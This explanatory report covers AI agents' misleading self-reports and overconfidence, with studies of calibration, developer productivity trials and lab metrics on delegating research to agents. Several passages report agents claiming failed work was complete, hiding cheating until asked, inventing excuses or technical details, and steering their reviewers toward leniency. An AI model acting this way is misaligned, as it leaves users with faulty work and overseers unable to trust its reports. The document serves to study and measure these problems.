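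Another agent ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. A third agent built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample and pointed out the flaw only when he asked whether there were any issues.

The agents also made excuses for stopping, such as time limits that didn't exist. Greenblatt set up a check that let an agent stop only after it had written that the work was thoroughly complete. Sometimes the agent wrote this when it was false. He almost never saw an agent say that it might have done a poor job.

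On very hard tasks without a clear automatic score, Opus 4.6 often cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat in well over half of the runs for some kinds of task. In one project, an agent combined the solutions that several other agents had separately written for the same problem. One of these solutions had scored well only by cheating, but the combining agent didn't make this clear until Greenblatt asked. By then he had wasted time improving the combined version.

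### The limits of one user's experience

These are one person's observations, and Greenblatt gives few counts. He often runs agents unsupervised for a long time, on work close to the limit of what they can do. He expects fewer problems when a person works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. He found that Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 but cheated more. This comparison is uncertain because he moved to harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, and that change may explain the additional cheating.

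Other users have described similar behaviour. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one user reports that several times a week Opus 4.6 breaks a test and then claims that the test was already failing. People with bad experiences are more likely to comment on such a post, so the comment is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs. In the shadow evaluation, by contrast, Opus 4.8 was mostly honest about its research, even though that work was very hard to check.

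Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be much smaller within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He thinks they are very likely to persist on work where even experts often disagree about quality. Another commenter saw an improvement in finishing whole tasks with Opus 4.7, which was released a few days after the post.

### A second model as reviewer

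One remedy is to have another agent check the work. Greenblatt found that a reviewer gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases, especially if he told it not to trust the first agent's description. On harder work, the reviewers were surprisingly easy to mislead, and some accepted a persuasive write-up of work the first agent hadn't done, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating involved.

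Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a more lenient review. A reviewer's high rating could also be a poor guide to progress, because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. In the shadow evaluation, the bigger problem was that agents didn't act properly on good objections.

Greenblatt eventually combined reviewers with a planning agent that split up the work and assigned anything the first agent had missed. He also used a checklist that agents had to complete before stopping. His impression is that measures tailored to his tasks solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the overall results worse because the agent spent too much time on it.

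### A reply from a laboratory employee

An AI laboratory employee who sometimes describes current systems as "pretty aligned" wrote a long reply in the LessWrong thread. The employee accepted Greenblatt's observations and concluded that misleading reports were more common than they had thought, but objected that the post ignored how much worse things could have been. A few years ago, it seemed plausible that systems this capable would pursue harmful goals of their own or secretly undermine their developers' oversight.

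The employee thought that current systems make their work look better than it is out of simple learned habits rather than a deliberate plan, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Such habits are easier to detect than a deliberate plan, and the main harm is that the systems are less useful on some tasks. The employee still considered this serious, because people may soon need AI systems to do safety research that is hard to check.

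Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of this but found it less reassuring. He thinks he would have given secret scheming only about a 2% chance at this level of ability, so its apparent absence didn't change his view much. He had been too optimistic about cheating, which he expected companies to fix before releasing a model. He was also somewhat surprised that models that cheat this much don't try harder to hide it. He reconstructed most of these expectations afterwards, so hindsight may have affected them.

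A third commenter described a more worrying case. A version of Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a job. When the user asked why that part was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. The employee replied that early versions had, in rare cases, taken steps to conceal mistakes, but believed that the final version no longer did. The commenter doubted that Anthropic's report showed this. Someone replied that, according to the report, the examples came from different versions, not necessarily the final one.

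Greenblatt and the employee agree that agents usually admit a problem when someone asks. For someone who delegates work, this matters more than their disagreement, because if they are right, asking directly about unfinished work is an easy way to check for it.

### Three explanations

An agent's report may be misleading because the agent can't tell that its work is incomplete or wrong. For example, it can't report that a detail is missing if it never found that detail. *AA-Briefcase*, a benchmark of office projects with thousands of source files, provides some support for this. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several sources. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

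The agent could see the set-up script's error messages, so inability doesn't easily explain that case. The agents' quick admissions also suggest that they could recognise the problems. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because asking whether the work is complete makes the agent look again and may hint that something is wrong. Greenblatt noticed that agents asked to look for issues sometimes assumed there was one. Researchers could ask the same question after complete and incomplete work, and count how often agents report problems that don't exist.

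Another explanation is that training rewards work that looks good. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for work that seems complete and nothing for work where it finds a hidden gap, and gives a points to an agent that openly admits a gap. If the grader finds a share d of hidden gaps, hiding one earns more on average whenever

1 − d > a.

If a report that admits a gap gets half a point, hiding the gap scores better on average unless the grader catches it at least half the time. When work is hard to check, the grader rarely catches hidden gaps, so training would favour reports that hide problems, even if nobody intended this.

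This fits Greenblatt's observation that the agents mostly skipped parts that were difficult and hard to check automatically. He thinks poor incentives in training are the main cause, but he can't inspect that training, so this is a guess. Aditya Singhal, an Amazon scientist whom Nolan interviewed, says human graders tended to prefer longer answers because they looked more thorough. He says developers then pushed models to be brief to save money, which can make the models do less than people asked without saying so.

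Something similar has been documented once. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip company AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. This shows that a developer's choices can accidentally reduce an agent's effort, but not that such choices caused the false reports Greenblatt saw.

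The remaining explanation is deliberate misreporting. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that models may break a rule when that is easier than following it, and then lie about it. The details Mythos Preview invented are the clearest example here, and the false claims that work was finished also look deliberate. But Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie. He attributes most of what he saw to habits from training and to reasoning that favours the agent's preferred answer.

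Training probably best explains most of Greenblatt's cases, because the agents left out information they had already seen and then gave it when he asked. Incapacity is more likely when an agent still can't find its mistake after someone asks it to look. To identify deliberate misreporting, researchers would need to find runs where the agent plans in its working notes to hide a problem, or where it reports more honestly when it expects someone to check.

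### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can measure part of the problem by asking agents how likely it is that they succeeded. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, from discrimination, which is whether its confidence separates successes from failures.

To calculate calibration error, researchers sort tasks into groups by stated confidence. In each group they take the difference between average confidence c and the success rate y, then average these differences:

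calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |y − c|

n is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task but succeeds on half of them is 30 points overconfident. Because its confidence never varies, it doesn't help anyone tell the agent's successes from its failures. The table compares this agent with two other invented agents that also succeed on half of their tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

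| What the agent says | Average overconfidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 30 points | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 50% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% on successes, 70% on failures | 30 points | 40 points | 1 | 0.25 |

The agent that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but a person would still have to check every task. The agent that says 90% or 70% is the most useful despite having the worst calibration error, because a person who notices the pattern needs to check only the tasks marked 70%.

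### Predictions on 100 coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that supplied Taste-Bench's engineering forks. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it and after it. It could read the code but couldn't run it. The last column of the table gives results for agents told to look for bugs before estimating.

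| Model | Tasks completed | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 39 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points | 55 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 34 points | 20 points |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the agents tell good work from bad. Their discrimination, which measures how well they did this, was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it. It fell slightly for all three models, but each drop could be due to chance.

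One task required adding a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, one agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the developer would have to know the setting's exact name. After seeing the code, another agent found it plausible and raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

The agents' estimates of their own success were less accurate than simply predicting each model's overall success rate. After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates had a Brier score of 0.40, where lower is better. Predicting the model's overall success rate for every task would have scored 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. The overall rate also did better for the other two models, even when the agents looked for bugs. Someone who keeps a record of an agent's past successes may therefore predict its results better from that record than from its stated confidence.

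The models could express doubt while they worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence in success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was 10 points too low. An agent that saw only the finished code then estimated the chance of success at 61%. Confidence during the work fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the drop was almost useless as a warning.

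These results suggest that some reports are misleading because agents can't judge work accurately. If agents simply favoured their own work, they should be less confident about other models' code. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex was 23 points more confident about its own code than about Gemini's, but Gemini was 19 points more confident about GPT's code than about its own. Both models were overconfident about their own code and each other's. Training could still have taught them to approve anything that looks finished.

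The study used models from late 2025 on fairly short tasks, with runs of up to about 15 minutes. The agents that estimated success couldn't run tests, although a working agent usually can. Newer agents that can test their work may judge it better.

### Newer models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Princeton team, which overlaps with the group behind the shadow evaluation, asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. The tests used 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench.

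Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So a newer agent's average confidence may be closer to its success rate, but users may still be unable to tell from its confidence which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately trained for better calibration. Higher success rates could also explain part of the improvement. If an agent reports 90% confidence on every task and its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 40 points to 10, but it is no better at judging its own work and its discrimination stays at 0.5. This explanation would fit the GAIA results, but the gain in discrimination on customer service tasks must have another cause.

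Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look overconfident. An earlier review had found faults in 24 of the 50 customer service tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration looked noticeably better on these tasks than on the full set, because agents no longer lost marks for being confident in a correct answer. If any hidden tests in the coding study rejected correct code, that study's overconfidence figures would also be too high.

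*Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026) scored the documentation of 45 browsing tools and lowered some of the scores after hands-on tests. Devin, for example, completed only 2 of 10 tasks, although its documentation earned full marks for tasks with several steps. News coverage in September 2026, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026), adds "despite claiming they can" to the headline, but the claims came from the companies that sell the tools. Nobody asked the agents how confident they were, so the study can't show whether they judge their own work well.

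### What reduced overconfidence

In the coding study, telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped most. Ordinary reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the failed attempts, compared with 45% for reviewers told to look for bugs. One failed attempt was a one-line fix meant to make a book identifier available. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, but the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out.

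Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. It didn't make GPT-5.2-Codex better at telling failures from successes, as its confidence fell by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues reduced calibration error much further, from 0.42 to 0.01, by statistically adjusting the ordinary estimates to match actual results. This adjustment requires a record of earlier outcomes and doesn't help a person decide which tasks to check.

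For the other two models, confidence fell more on failures than on successes. It fell 18 points on failures and 5 on successes for Gemini, and 16 and 8 points for Claude. This suggests their reviewers found real problems, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

Using the lower of the estimates from before and after the work also helped, reducing calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude.

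The three models were usually wrong even when they agreed. Before work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. When they reviewed the finished code for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

All of these reviewers judged the code without seeing the first agent's account of its work. Greenblatt's reviewers often also had to deal with a persuasive report, so a bug-hunting reviewer might miss more failures in a project like his. The reviewers in the coding study also couldn't run tests, so its results don't show how much a person would gain by writing tests in advance and requiring the agent to pass them.

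## What people expected of delegation and what was measured

Agents often overestimate their own work, and the people who use them can make the same mistake. In early 2025, a group of experienced software developers believed AI tools had cut their working time by a fifth, but the tools had lengthened it by about as much. AI companies now hand far more work to agents and publish figures about it, including staff estimates, success rates and the share of research that a model leads. These figures show that agents do much more of the work than a year ago, but they contain little direct evidence on how well agents make decisions.

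### METR's 2025 trial

Most earlier studies of AI and programming used artificial tasks or counted output, such as lines of code, which can rise without any gain in productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that avoided both problems. Sixteen developers listed real issues from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 issues, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

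The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. They also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
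| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. But even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone forecast.

Each developer completed about 15 tasks, yet their average estimate of how AI affected their speed changed by only four points. Experience doesn't easily correct this kind of error, because a developer never sees how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. The developers also seem to have misjudged when AI would help. They were free to ignore it on the tasks that permitted it, so someone who used it only when it saved time would have finished those tasks at least as fast, on average, as without it.

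The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the developers worked closely with a tool in code they knew very well, rather than leaving an agent alone for hours. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to other settings or later models. A participant also explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back important or daunting tasks in case the coin flip meant working without AI. This problem was much worse in the next trial.

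### Why the 2026 follow-up is hard to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | 2025 trial | Follow-up, original developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
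| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the original developers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes it as essentially unchanged. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But six of the original developers are missing from the second estimate, and those who came back may not be typical.

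The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

For example, suppose ten tasks would each take the same time without AI, and AI saves 10% of that time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The true saving is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%, but if developers submit only the seven tasks with the smaller saving, the trial finds a saving of 10%.

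Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concluded that AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates of the speed-up are likely too low, but it considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the error. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. One of its overall estimates was only 20%, even with assumptions that deliberately favoured a high result.

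METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Neither change fully solves the timing problem. When one person supervises several agents, the hours that person spends on a task may have little to do with how long the task takes.

### Faster work and more valuable work

People can also be right about their speed and still overestimate what they gain. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI, but the median increase in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

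The speed-up and the increase in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day on analysis without AI, and the other four having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken 36 hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 40 hours without AI, so the speed-up is fivefold. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as six hours of analysis, the day produced as much value as ten hours of analysis, which is 1.25 times the value of eight hours.

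The value estimates may be too high as well. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and the respondents may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

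### Staff estimates at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude work they would not otherwise have done, like the dashboard. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic nevertheless expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on overestimation, but still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

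METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence in a risk report, objecting to its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff reported a 12-fold gain in October with the best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

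A large personal gain and a much smaller company-wide one can both be real. If agents make a share p of the work k times faster and leave the rest unchanged, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. With k = 12 and p = 0.55, the result is about 2. Anthropic has already met such a limit, because people can't review code as fast as agents write it. The formula doesn't make the staff's estimates accurate, but it shows why a doubling of company-wide progress can't refute them.

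Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version of METR's report, so outsiders can't check the estimate well.

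### Success on open-ended coding sessions

Anthropic also measures the share of its staff's coding sessions in which Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like, that share rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem, access to the system and very little else. Claude chose how to search for the cause, and its method was sensible. It tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

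The rise from 26% to 76% is large enough that some of it is probably real. But another Claude model judged the sessions, and staff decided which problems to hand over. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can shift the rate over short periods. A user who wrongly believes an agent's report has no reason to correct it, so some failures could count as successes if the judge misses them too.

### What it means for Claude to lead

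In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a new index, which uses a scale of automation levels (AL) that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main definitions and results:

| Level | Who does what | Share of work in August |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | No AI involvement, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
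| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | 64% to 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a person | None |

People still set the direction of the quarter of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads". A person decides what the task is and supervises the work, while Claude decides most of what happens in between. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says people still have the advantage in research judgement, which includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

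Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, which draw on internal records such as Slack messages. If those records overstate what the agents did, as agents' own reports sometimes do, the index will too. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key figures, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

Work can also move from AL3 to AL4 for different reasons, all of which raise the index. Claude may have started making better choices, so people no longer need to direct it closely, or people may have become busier or more trusting.

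### OpenAI's research intern

Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

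OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, which showed that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

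Agents also needed help with longer tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. These successes therefore often depended partly on someone's judgement during the work. This is consistent with the claim, because OpenAI's definition includes human direction.

The intervention rate is hard to use as a measure of the agents' decisions. A person may intervene because the agent chose a bad direction, because it lacked a password, or because the goal changed. The rate also depends on how often people rescue a failing run. Suppose agents complete 40 of 100 tasks alone and people rescue another 45. People intervened in 45 of the 85 successes, or 53%. If they let 20 of the rescued runs fail instead, the rate falls to 25 of 65, or 38%, although the agents are no better.

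An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. The excluded tasks may include a disproportionate share of research without a clear answer, and agents have made some of their worst decisions in such research.

### Naam's reading of OpenAI's chart

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's data show that agents are much less capable than benchmarks suggest. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he points out that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that the agents' 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. METR had put Mythos Preview's at about three hours. Naam also estimates that July's results were close to the average for January to July.

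In his November update, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards because some requests are ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools fail. If agents otherwise fail at a constant rate over the length of a task, an extra 10% of tasks that fail regardless of length would cut the 80% horizon by nearly half. However, Naam reports that the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

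Part of the gap may be because METR and OpenAI count different people's time. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times longer than regular staff in METR's comparison. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a task that takes them 15 minutes could take a newcomer between 75 minutes and four and a half hours, a range that includes METR's three hours.

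Naam accepts that the two kinds of tasks differ, but argues that the gap between benchmarks and research at OpenAI and Google is now too large for that difference to explain. He estimates the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Both estimates rely on METR-style horizons that he extrapolated from general capability scores, because METR's suite can't measure the newest models reliably. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

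The 80% horizon may also fail to reflect progress on longer tasks, because agents can improve quickly on those while still failing one short task in seven. In OpenAI's later figures, agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites METR's report on Anthropic and an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in reply to Naam. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models are already good at, where persistence uncovers many easy gains. Neither reply contradicts Naam's numbers. A laboratory can also move faster even if its agents rarely finish a task alone, because its researchers can correct them.

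### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Ajeya Cotra forecast that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but within weeks she thought this was too cautious and raised her guess to over 100 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she explains that this was partly because of an imprecise estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's suite also had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to check her new forecast.

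Others also expected too little. METR's team hadn't expected AI to accelerate research substantially, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated a speed-up of close to 2 times for Anthropic, although the low end of its range, 1.3, would make Greenblatt's forecast about right.

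In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Nobody can measure how far off he was unless he recorded a numerical forecast with a date beforehand.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, is easier to check. It implied that by July 2026 the best agents would succeed 80% of the time on METR-style software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Naam compares this with the 15 minutes he estimates for OpenAI's research tasks and concludes that the scenario was 44 times too optimistic. His comparison exaggerates the error because the two figures refer to different kinds of task. A forecast of "what agents can do" that doesn't name the kind of task can be too cautious for some tasks and too optimistic for others.

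### Records that would measure decisions

More output is weak evidence of better decisions, because an agent that picks the wrong experiment can still write a lot of code for it. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros on 22,000 developers, in which review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual output.

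As evidence, a larger share of work led by a model has the same weakness. Suppose agents lead a quarter of the work at each of two companies. At one, they choose the better approach 90% of the time. At the other, they do so only 60% of the time, but the company has enough computing power to try everything twice. Both companies would get the same score on Anthropic's index.

Even the data closest to decisions are ambiguous. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up very little of it. This suggests that people make most of these choices themselves, but the share of text understates how much a choice matters, because choosing between two experiments takes a sentence while coding one takes thousands of lines. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and its monitor blocked about one in 47,000. However, the monitor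 checks for dangerous behaviour, so it would not block a decision that wasted a week but did no harm.

Companies could learn much more if they kept a few additional records for a random sample of delegated tasks:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The person's and the agent's forecasts of success, time and cost before the work starts | Whether expectations match results |
| The options at each major choice, and the evidence the agent had then | Whether the choice was good at the time |
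| The reason for every intervention | Whether people correct bad directions, repair faulty work or just provide access |
| A check by someone who hasn't read the agent's report | Whether the work really succeeded |
| Whether anyone still uses the result three months later | Whether the task was worth doing |

Anthropic could also run a randomized trial of decisions. When a researcher and an agent disagreed about the next step, a coin flip would decide whose choice to follow, and a reviewer who didn't know whose it was would judge the result. Unlike Anthropic's next-step test, this trial would show what happened after each choice, and it wouldn't start from moments when the person had gone wrong. If one side's choices succeeded 60% of the time and the other's 50%, the company would need about 390 disagreements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It has around 30,000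 agents at work at any moment, so it could probably collect that many quickly.
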